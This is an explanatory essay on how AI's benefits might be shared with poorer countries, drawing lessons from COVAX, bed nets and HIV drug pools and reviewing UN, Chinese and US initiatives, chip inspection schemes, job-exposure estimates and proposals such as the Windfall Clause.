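COVAX tried to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world at once. The World Health Organization, the vaccine fund Gavi and the vaccine research funder CEPI set it up in 2020. Rich countries were to pay for their own doses, and donors were to pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of each participating country's population.

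COVAX, the global program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on February 24, 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. Most earlier vaccines took years to reach poor countries. But COVAX delivered less than half of its target on time. It reached 1 billion doses in January 2022 and nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

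Rich countries signed their own contracts for COVID-19 vaccines first. In May 2020, the United States promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for at least 300 million doses of a vaccine that had not yet been shown to work. COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing program, had to raise money before it could make firm commitments on that scale, and by the end of the year it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer economies.

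A government that wanted to be safe also had good reason to order more vaccine than it needed. If each of four vaccines has an independent 50% chance of working, a country that orders enough of one for everybody has a 50% chance of being protected, and ordering enough of all four raises that to 94%. But on average two will work, leaving the country with twice as many working doses as it needs. When many rich countries do this, they take up most of the early production, even if they later give the surplus away.

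COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. More factories would have helped, but they needed manufacturing know-how as well as legal permission. Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no company mass-produced the vaccine independently. Moderna shared its know-how only with its own contractors, and the South African company Afrigen took until early 2022 to make a laboratory-scale copy.

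### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Technology | Who paid for the invention | Who could make copies | Local adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop varieties | Foundations and aid agencies | Any farmer with seed | Public breeders, later for African crops |
| Bed nets | Mostly manufacturers | Factories, with donors as buyers | Little needed |
| HIV drugs in the pool | Drug companies and public research | Licensed generic manufacturers | Combined pills and children's versions |
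| Covid-19 vaccines | Governments and companies | Companies with the developer's know-how | Some vaccines needed only a refrigerator |
| Open-weight AI | Mostly companies with other income | Anyone with a suitable computer | Small grants, as for Sunflower in Uganda |
| Closed AI | Investors and customers | Only the developer and its chosen hosts | Mostly where customers can pay |

AI costs money each time somebody uses it, like a daily HIV pill and unlike a bed net. For a basic chatbot, this cost is small. At the price Epoch AI found for simple questions, asking ten a day costs about $1.46 a year. The $6 that buys a bed net would therefore pay for four years of questions, which is about as long as the nets in Kenya lasted (three to five years). The main difference is that somebody has to pay for computing every year, whereas a donor can buy a net once and leave.

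Waste is also a different problem for AI than for bed nets. An unused net wastes $6, whereas an unused AI account costs almost nothing if the funder pays by use. The cost of AI comes from heavy use, perhaps for things of little value. The finding that a small fee keeps out many poor people probably applies to basic AI services, and requiring a bank card may well have the same effect. But that finding doesn't justify unlimited free use of agents that run for hours. A limited free allowance would control the cost without keeping people from signing up. The case for a subsidy is also weaker than it was for nets, because one person's use of a chatbot seldom benefits others in the way a net protects the neighbours.

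AI models go out of date within months, while a good crop variety can last for years. This is usually not a serious problem for users, because the new model appears in the same app. They don't have to start again, as people did when telephones replaced telegraphs. Developers who adapt models have more work to do, but they can reuse their text and tests, as Sunbird AI did with Sunflower. The Green Revolution also needed renewal, and yields kept rising for decades partly because breeders kept improving the seed after the first release. A fund that paid for a single open model and then closed would miss the later improvements.

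Users can also lose access to a closed model after it has been delivered, as happened abroad with Fable 5. By contrast, when India held back vaccine exports, people who were already vaccinated stayed protected. Downloaded weights, like seed, remain usable after the supplier stops providing them.

AI models can be copied without a factory, which removes the worst of COVAX's problems, the wait for doses to be manufactured. But the computers that run the models are limited, and in a shortage their owners will probably serve the customers who signed contracts first. A joint buyer of computing power would therefore need money in hand before the shortage began. If it still couldn't buy enough, poorer countries could run older and smaller models on the computers they already had.

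The patent pool is harder to copy for AI. Patents are public, so a drug company can license one without giving up a secret. The weights of a closed model are secret, and one careless licensee could leak them to the whole world. Pills made for Uganda can also be smuggled into richer countries, but only box by box. A company that wanted to help poor countries would find it safer to keep the weights to itself and lower its price there, but it could later raise the price again.

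The need for local adaptation is the lesson that applies best to AI. African farmers waited almost two decades longer for improved cassava than Asian farmers did for rice, because research had concentrated on the crops of richer places. Language models have a similar bias towards English. But adapting a model takes hours of computing, rather than the years needed to breed a new crop. Speakers of Acholi or Quechua will mostly be waiting for somebody to pay for collecting text and checking the model's answers.

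## What can countries do together?

People speak Quechua in Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador and a few neighbouring countries. If one government pays for a good collection of Quechua text and a set of tests for medical advice, developers in the other countries can use them too. Every government would gain, but each would rather another one paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects much of what countries might share in AI.

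Suppose four countries share a language, and every $1 million spent on text, recordings and tests is worth $400,000 to each of them. The group gets $1.6 million of value for each $1 million, so the work is worth doing. If each country's share of the cost is $1 million, any one of them faces this choice:

| Net gain to one country | It pays | It doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The other three pay | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
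| The other three don't pay | −$600,000 | 0 |

The country is $600,000 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, none of them pays, and each misses a gain of $600,000.

The four could agree that no pledge counts unless all of them pay. A country that refuses then gets nothing instead of $1.2 million, so paying becomes the better choice. This is harder with a hundred countries. If all of them must pay, any one can block the project, and if 80 are enough, each will hope to be one of the 20 that don't pay. Sometimes one country pays for everybody, because it has so many of the speakers that its own gain exceeds the whole cost.

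Countries can also exclude those that don't pay from using what the others fund. A shared computing centre can easily give accounts only to its members' researchers. But a collection of text is worth most when anyone can use it, so restricting access wastes much of its value. Countries should therefore find it easier to share the cost of computers than of text and tests, although text and tests are what small languages often lack.

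### What the United Nations has produced

In 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. It led to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, a meeting open to every government. The members also asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to pay for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries.

The panel's 40 experts wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report's findings, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), show that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so. The panel's chairs declined to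 recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. By either count, it was far more inclusive than the rich-country meetings where most international talks on AI had been held.

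The UN dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs but raised no money. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds promise if countries build skills and institutions as well as widening access; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. These points don't commit governments to do anything, and hardly any government would object to them.

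The participants also had different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed them. It describes universal access as the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

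### A global fund for AI

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed a voluntary fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would give grants to the countries with the least AI capacity, so that each would have some computing power, local data, trained people, models it could adapt and a national plan. The fund would aim to bring a group of countries to this level within two to four years and could then close.

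Guterres asked for the full $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, 2026, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*). He said this was less than 1% of the yearly revenue of a single large technology company (Patel, 2026, *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity*). The World Bank expects five American companies to invest $775 billion in 2026, or $3 billion about every day and a half. But even with a sum this small, the free-rider problem remains, because each donor can still hope that the others will pay.

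The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. That would pay for a lot of text collection, training and rented computing, but not for the $150 million data centre in the earlier example.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, or at most 2.5 cents on a $50 purchase. Its precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, the health agency that set up the Medicines Patent Pool. At that rate, about $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. The airline charge was also compulsory for passengers, while the donations would be voluntary, and a platform could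 stop making them if its competitors refused to donate.

Another suggestion is to borrow against future aid. Donors to the vaccine fund Gavi signed legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds that the donors' payments would gradually repay. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Such bonds could give an AI fund the early money that COVAX lacked. The report recommends them particularly for large projects such as data centres, but donors could still be paying for the chips ten years after the chips became obsolete. The bonds would suit text collections and training better, because these last longer.

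In July 2026, Guterres said he would "soon" present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to share training and expertise. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much depends on his successor. A new Secretary-General with other priorities could easily drop the fund.

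A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, twenty times the size of the UN's. But according to the UN report, several recent announcements gave no clear source of money, and many funds serve a single region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

### The Chinese and American programmes

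China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries build their own abilities rather than as an exclusive club. Tanner and colleagues report a private discussion among experts in July 2026, in which speakers noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. They thought the organisation was mostly for show. One suggestion was that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, and Sunbird AI's use of Qwen in Uganda fits that view.

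The United States relies more on selling. Under an executive order of July 2025, the government invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications, and it can support the sales with loans and guarantees. Buying a package may give a country a working system sooner than assembling one itself. But the programme is meant to increase American exports, so it is poorly suited to countries that can't pay.

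The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July it invited applications for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted to know whether they could count on continued access to American models. Their worry was reasonable, because a country that buys a complete American package can lose all of it at once.

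| Initiative | Agreed or requested | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A three-year term | One report |
| UN Global Dialogue | Meetings in 2026 and 2027 | One meeting and a summary |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion requested | Recommendations still to come |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | A founding agreement |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, up to $150 million in grants | A call for applications |

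Governments have so far created forums much faster than they have funded anything. The free-rider problem makes this unsurprising, because attending a meeting costs little and a country that stays away may lose influence. The initiatives are also very young, and the UN's meetings could still lead to a fund.

### Building AI together

Some much more ambitious proposals would have countries develop advanced AI jointly. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European governments pooled their money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a similar pressure in AI, where the largest training runs now cost far more than any university can afford.

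Access would depend on whether the laboratory published its models' weights. If it did, everyone could use the models, including countries that had paid nothing, so members would need some other reason to pay, such as a say in which languages and problems the laboratory worked on. If it kept the weights private, it could give members' researchers and public services free use of the models and charge everybody else. The laboratory would then be easier to fund, but poor countries would benefit only if they could join cheaply.

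Countries could afford a modest joint laboratory. Renting the computing for Switzerland's Apertus model would cost roughly $22 million, so twenty countries could rent ten times as much for $11 million each. Latam-GPT shows that neighbouring countries can cooperate on a model. The laboratory's models would not be the best available, but like Apertus they would support local languages and be under public control.

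A joint laboratory for frontier AI would be much harder to set up, because advanced AI has military uses. Belfield thinks a shared project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage. He proposes a partnership led by the United States with allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and several European countries, together with the leading companies. The partners would share the cost of building very large computing clusters and training frontier models on them.

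His model for access is the F-35 fighter programme, which groups allies into three tiers based on how much they paid. A country's tier affects how much technology it gets, which contracts its companies can bid for, and how early it receives the aircraft. In the AI partnership, the United States would probably have first access and make the final decisions. Its allies could give their views or withdraw. They would have some influence because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and cheap electricity from places such as Canada.

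Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peace, avoiding hostile races and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and the one for peace is debatable. He argues that a rival would fear a surprise attack less if many governments knew what the project was doing. But China might find an alliance of all its rivals more threatening than the United States alone.

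The argument from cost has also weakened. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be one of the largest bets any company had ever made. American companies are now investing on that scale without help from US allies. They may not need the allies' money, though a partnership could still give those allies more control over advanced AI.

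As it stands, the proposal would do little for poor countries. The proposed members are rich democracies, and tiers based on payment put anyone with little money last. Poor countries would get only what the members decided to sell or give them, unless the founding agreement reserved some access for them, such as a fixed share of the computing time.

### Access in return for safety

Belfield also describes a bargain open to more countries. It is modelled on nuclear power, where states agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and can then import nuclear material. An international AI agency would set safety rules for training the most powerful models, and the states that control the supply of advanced chips would sell large quantities only to countries that followed the rules. Some versions would add money, monitored access to private models or promises of military protection.

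| | Leading states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| What they give | Advanced chips, and perhaps access to models or money | Rules for large training runs, records of chips, inspections |
| What they get | Fewer dangerous projects in places they can't see | Technology they couldn't make themselves |
| How they might cheat | Withdraw access later, or add unrelated demands | Resell chips, train in secret, or host developers avoiding the rules |

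Inspectors would start with a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have its own identity number, and sellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies would be enough at first. If a chip went missing, the last registered owner would be responsible.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 50 from the register at random, the chance that all 50 are where they should be is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only 1,000 are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the register is complete, because inspectors can't sample chips that aren't on it.

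Inspectors could also check where chips are. An inspector's computer would send a coded request to a chip and time the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip is 1,000 kilometres further away than it should be, the round trip takes at least 10 milliseconds longer. A quick response shows that the chip is nearby, because no response can arrive faster than the signal travels, but a late one may only mean that the network is slow.

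These checks mostly apply to the countries that receive chips. It is harder to hold a leading state to its promises. For example, Britain and Canada supplied research and scientists to help the United States build the atomic bomb, but the Americans kept them out of decisions and refused to share the bomb after the war. If a state got far ahead in AI, its partners might be even less able to punish it for breaking an agreement.

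Distrust of the leading state also makes the other side more likely to cheat. Suppose access is worth $50 million a year to a country, but it could make $200 million once by reselling its chips and then lose access for good. If it sees a 90% chance each year that the leading state will continue the arrangement, its future access is worth $450 million, ignoring interest, so it does better by keeping its word. If it sees only a 60% chance, future access is worth $75 million, and it does better by reselling. The Fable 5 ban gave every country a reason to lower its estimate of that chance.

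Both sides could begin with small, reversible steps and increase their commitments as trust grows. A leading state could also deposit money with a neutral body, which would pay the other countries if access stopped. It also helps that chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that cheats can't rely on its old stock for long. Still, such arrangements take time. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s.

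An agreement could make the world safer and still do little to bring the benefits of AI to the poorest countries. Belfield wants it to cover only large quantities of the most advanced chips, so it would hardly affect a developer who rents a server or two. Malawi has no prospect of training a frontier model, so other countries would gain little from its promise not to train one dangerously. Leading states would have more reason to reward countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which can afford huge data centres.

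### Can sharing work without becoming a means of control?

Dennis and colleagues list two objections that apply to all these schemes. Benefit sharing may be too hard to arrange because the countries and companies that would have to provide it have competing interests. If it does happen, powerful states may use it to pressure weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests. Some governments would count that as an advantage, since gaining influence is one of their reasons for sharing.

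*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) expects international efforts to share AI's benefits to strengthen the United States and China further. It argues that earlier agreements seldom changed who held power. In global health, poorer countries supplied genetic resources for research but usually did not get the resulting products, including those used in pandemics. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most poorer countries still depend on the major powers for space technology.

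The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a strong counterexample to the objection that sharing is intractable, though the meagre results of sharing AI so far support that objection. The fund has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, even though each donor could have let others pay. AIDS was killing millions of people when the fund began, and donors could see which medicines their money would buy. An AI fund has no equally urgent purpose, and the evidence that AI improves health or incomes is still limited. Donors might be more willing to pay for something specific, such as recordings in 50 languages, than for "AI capacity". Dennis and colleagues likewise suggest starting with basic digital infrastructure and useful applications, which carry little risk.

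The same health fund partly answers the objection about control. Recipient governments and affected communities sit on its board alongside donors, countries design their own programmes, and independent experts review the proposals. The UN report recommends similar rules for AI, including public records of who gives money and how the fund spends it. Donors would keep considerable power because they could stop contributing. But a single donor would find it harder to punish a country for its votes at the UN if other governments had to approve the decision.

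The form of the help also matters, because a country that loses API access still keeps its trained engineers and its text data. Some proposed safeguards would make dependence worse. Belfield mentions chips that need regular digital permission to keep working. These would discourage smuggling, but they would also let the supplier shut off chips that another country's hospitals rely on. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reduce this danger but slow the response to real cheating.

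A country can also refuse an offer with bad terms. Refusing gives it more leverage before its public services depend on the supplier, especially if it has a second offer.

### What poorer countries have to bargain with

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its market to demand better terms for poorer countries in general. AI companies have offered free subscriptions in India, which shows that they want Indian users, but these offers didn't give India the means to build competing systems. India also has reasons to bargain only for itself, and a deal that brought it data centres and jobs would not help a country like Niger.

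Some countries have minerals, cheap energy or useful locations. Pax Silica is partly about securing minerals, and Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan joined in 2026. A government with something that chipmakers need could ask for computing time or training for its engineers as part of the deal. Countries without such resources probably have less bargaining power. They may have only their membership in such agreements to offer, though that is worth something while the United States and China are both seeking partners.

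The rivalry between the two powers also helps poorer countries. Tanner and colleagues report that several companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less available or affordable, or are combining the two. A government that can credibly do the same is better able to negotiate prices and resist conditions. It loses that advantage if a supplier insists on exclusive use, so the right to use several suppliers may be worth more than a discount.

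Small countries could also negotiate as a group. Ten countries with 5 million people each would form a market of 50 million, which a company would have more reason to serve in local languages. But this approach also has a free-rider problem, because the company can offer one member a better private deal to leave the group. Such deals would be harder to hide if countries published their contracts. Because Malta refused to publish its contract with OpenAI, the next small country has to negotiate without knowing what Malta paid.

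Text and recordings in local languages give a country less bargaining power than they seem to. Once the country publishes them, any company can train on them and owes nothing. The country could instead license them to companies that agree to serve its speakers free or cheaply, while letting local developers use them at no cost. But a company might well decline, since few of those speakers can pay, and the restriction would then make it harder to train AI in the country's own language.

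Many governments are also poorly prepared for such negotiations. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members. A strategy can be simple, but officials need to know which services they want, what these should cost and what would happen if a supplier left. A group of small countries could share a few lawyers and engineers to help with all of this, which would cost far less than a data centre.

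## Who keeps the income from AI?

A small country could negotiate well, get a good AI service for all its people and still receive none of the seller's profits. How much this matters depends on how much of AI's value becomes profit, and on whether people can still earn a living from their work.

### How a sale divides the gain

When someone buys an AI service, both sides usually gain. The buyer's gain, called consumer surplus, is what the service is worth to them minus the price. The seller's gain, called producer surplus, is the price minus the cost of serving that customer. Suppose a service is worth $50 a month to a shopkeeper and costs the company $5 a month to run.

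| Monthly price | Shopkeeper's gain | Company's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $2 | $43 | $45 |
| $20 | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| $6 | $44 | $1 | $45 |

The shopkeeper has access at all three prices, and the total gain is the same. The price only determines how the shopkeeper and the company split that gain. The company must also recover the cost of training the model from its share. Competition matters even to people who can already afford the service, because it pushes the price towards the bottom row.

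### How much inventors have kept

In the past, users have received nearly all of the gain from new technology. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that American companies capture only a tiny fraction of innovation's value to society as extra profit. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, puts the share at about 2.2% for businesses outside farming since the Second World War.

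That figure combines two estimates. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the yearly gain from an invention. That profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them or find something better, while society goes on benefiting. Suppose an invention saves the world $100 every year. The inventor earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. If people value $1 now as much as $1.09 a year from now (a rate chosen here because it roughly reproduces the result), all the savings are worth about $1,211 today and the inventor's profits about $26, or 2.2%.

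Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show what happens when investors overestimate how much of the value they create companies can keep. If internet-era companies initially created an extra $75 billion of value a year and could keep 90% of it, their shares would, on plausible assumptions, be worth $6 trillion more, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, the same calculation gives a rise of about $470 billion.

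Something similar is likely with AI, because the price of a given level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year and open-weight models let many companies sell nearly the same product. A model that leads the market today may have a cheap rival within months, so its profits could fade faster than 20% a year.

But the 2.2% is an average across a whole economy over half a century, and the share for AI could be different. Training frontier models costs so much that few companies can compete, and the owners of scarce chips and data centres may keep a larger share than the model makers do. The figure also covers only profits beyond a normal return on capital, so the owners' total income is higher. Even at 2.2%, innovators would keep about $220 billion a year if AI added $10 trillion a year to the world's welfare.

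Even if the estimate holds for AI, it doesn't show how the other 98% is divided among countries. Users receive that share as lower prices and better services, so a country with few users receives little of it. The estimate also doesn't show what happens to people who used to sell the work that AI now does more cheaply.

### How a country could lose with full access

A country that relies on income from selling labour to foreigners could lose more from AI than its people gain by using it. In an invented example, a country of 50 million people has 1 million call-centre workers, each earning $4,000 a year from foreign clients. AI replaces half of them, and the 500,000 who lose their jobs find others that pay $1,500 a year. The country loses $1.25 billion a year. If everyone there also gets free AI worth $10 a year to them, the country gains back $500 million and is $750 million worse off overall.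 It would break even only if AI were worth $25 a year to each person. The world as a whole might still gain, because the foreign clients now pay much less for the same service.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that labour-saving technology could make it harder for poorer countries to grow through exports, as many have done. Those countries sold goods and services that take a lot of labour, which they could supply cheaply. Foreign companies built factories there, workers learned new skills, and local firms moved on to more valuable products. Labour-saving technology lowers the price of what poorer countries sell and gives foreign companies less reason to move there, so countries that haven't begun to grow this way may never do so. Dennis and colleagues cite related work by Korinek, Schindler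 and Stiglitz as a reason to think that AI could help rich countries more, or sooner, and so widen the gap.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) tries to measure how many jobs AI could affect. It uses an index that rates 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by whether generative AI could technically do them. AI is more likely to automate jobs with high ratings and to help workers do jobs with moderate ratings. The World Bank's announcement of the report (2026) gives the shares of jobs for two groups of countries.

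| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to help from AI | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Either | 20.7% | 32.9% |

In the report's foreword, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, gives larger shares for automation, less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones, without saying how he measured them. "Less than a tenth" is consistent with the 4.5% for automation alone, but "more than a third" is much closer to the 32.9% for jobs that AI could affect in either way. The foreword may therefore be comparing automation alone in developing economies with both kinds of effect in high-income ones. Estimates also depend on how high a task has to score before it counts. The World Bank treats about a quarter of occupations as exposed, while some other studies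 count the top half and so report higher shares. The figures of 4.5% and 14.2% are safer to compare because they use the same definition.

### Call centres and software

The jobs most open to automation are a small share of employment in poorer countries, but they are disproportionately important. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as software, finance and professional work provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people. Jobs like these are also among the few good ones open to young graduates. In parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where several countries export such services, more than a quarter of young people are unemployed.

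Some of this work is already shrinking. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, and entry-level workers in India were among the worst affected. Companies with foreign owners or customers cut hiring more than purely local ones, which is consistent with the pressure coming through trade. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025.

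It is too early to conclude that outsourcing is collapsing. Listings on a freelance platform don't directly measure jobs, and clients who leave the platform may still hire workers in the same country. The World Bank cites some studies that find AI increases outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others that find no effect. Among 84 economies, online job advertisements for roles that AI could replace fell clearly in high-income countries after ChatGPT came out, but the average fall elsewhere was small enough to be due to chance. Cities such as Manila or Bangalore could still have had serious losses, even though the average fall was small.

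### The optimistic reading

The same figures can support a hopeful conclusion. In low- and middle-income countries, AI could help with 3.6 jobs for every one it might automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. Doctors, teachers and experienced managers are also scarce in poorer countries, so the World Bank sees AI's main promise there in helping workers do more. If a hospital has never had a radiologist, a nurse who can read scans with AI's help makes it more productive without putting a radiologist out of work.

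Some countries also earn money by making AI hardware. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods. This trade does little for countries without an electronics industry.

But jobs at low risk of automation are often also unlikely to benefit from AI. Many jobs in poorer countries consist of planting, carrying or sewing, which a text generator can't do. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing economies. Both groups grow faster, but the developing economies' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so catching up would take more than twice as long.

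The job figures also leave out the danger that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, because the index measures whether generative AI could do a worker's own tasks. A garment worker in Bangladesh scores low, but she could still lose her job if the European factories her employer competes with had robots that could sew. The World Bank also warns that cheap labour may become less of an advantage as robots become more capable. In its scenario for rapid progress, in which AI spreads to manual work, three-quarters of occupations are exposed by 2035, along with more than half of all employment in low- and middle-income countries.

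### If AI replaces most labour

So far, the gains from new machines have reached most people largely through their wages. A worker with a tractor produces more than one with a hoe, and employers compete to hire him. Wages stop spreading the gains if the machine no longer needs a worker.

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of capital. AI then doubles output to $200 but reduces the workers' share to 20%. Workers now receive $40 and owners $160, so people who live only from wages have lost a third of their income even though the economy is twice as rich. Better access to AI doesn't solve this, because an employer who can run the same system for a few dollars has no reason to pay somebody to run it. The distribution of income then depends on who owns the systems and who can tax them.

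Governments would have a related problem, since they depend heavily on taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%. If capital gets 80%, the maximum falls to 0.2 / 1.1, or 18%. The government would lose most of its tax base as more people needed its help.

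Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labour's share of income falls but people still account for most consumption, so the government can tax what they buy. In the second, AI systems also use most of the economy's resources, and the government has to take a share of the AI capital. Irwin and colleagues expect this second stage only in the most extreme forecasts.

The second stage would be especially hard on countries where nobody owns AI companies. A rich state could tax its own billionaires, but Malawi can't tax the shareholders of a company in California. There is also a political risk. Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, which has less need of productive, contented citizens. Oil money didn't have this effect in Norway, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This risk is a reason to settle people's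 claims on the income early, while governments still need their work and taxes.

### Proposals for sharing the income

The main proposals differ in who would collect the money and how a company could escape paying.

| Proposal | Who collects | Who receives | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A body named in a contract | Whoever the contract names | Not signing, or moving profits to a firm that hasn't signed |
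| Trust for all people | Trustees | Everyone, perhaps in equal shares | Giving it few shares, or paying no dividends |
| Tax on AI use | The tax office where the user lives | That country's citizens | Under-reporting use |
| Public or global shareholding | A national or international fund | Citizens of one country, or of all | Moving the valuable business into another company |

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding contract now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The expected cost to a company is low because such profits are unlikely, and signing may improve its reputation. In the report's illustrative version, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

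If world output is $120 trillion, a company with yearly profits of $2 trillion would pay $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profits.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% | $120 billion | 0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $800 billion | $160 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | 0 | 0 |

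A company with profits of $200 billion, which is huge by today's standards, would pay only $800 million. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome and would raise very little before then. It is also voluntary, which weakens it. A company that doesn't sign can offer investors more money, and one that does sign could later try to avoid paying by spending its profits on expansion, shifting them to a subsidiary or challenging the contract in court. A company that owed large sums under the clause might also be richer than most of the governments whose courts had to enforce it.

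**A trust for all people.** Trustees could receive the money and hold it for everyone alive, with a legal duty to use it for their benefit. If they divided the $170.8 billion equally among 8.2 billion people, each would get about $21 a year. That would hardly be noticeable in Switzerland, but it would help a family living on a few hundred dollars a year. If the trust paid only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $244, but it would first have to identify them.

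Equal payments are simpler and harder for officials to manipulate, but the trust would still have to reach people without bank accounts or identity papers and stop others from claiming twice. The trust could also hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. The United Nations' proposed fund would instead give countries grants for skills and equipment and leave the ownership of AI as it is.

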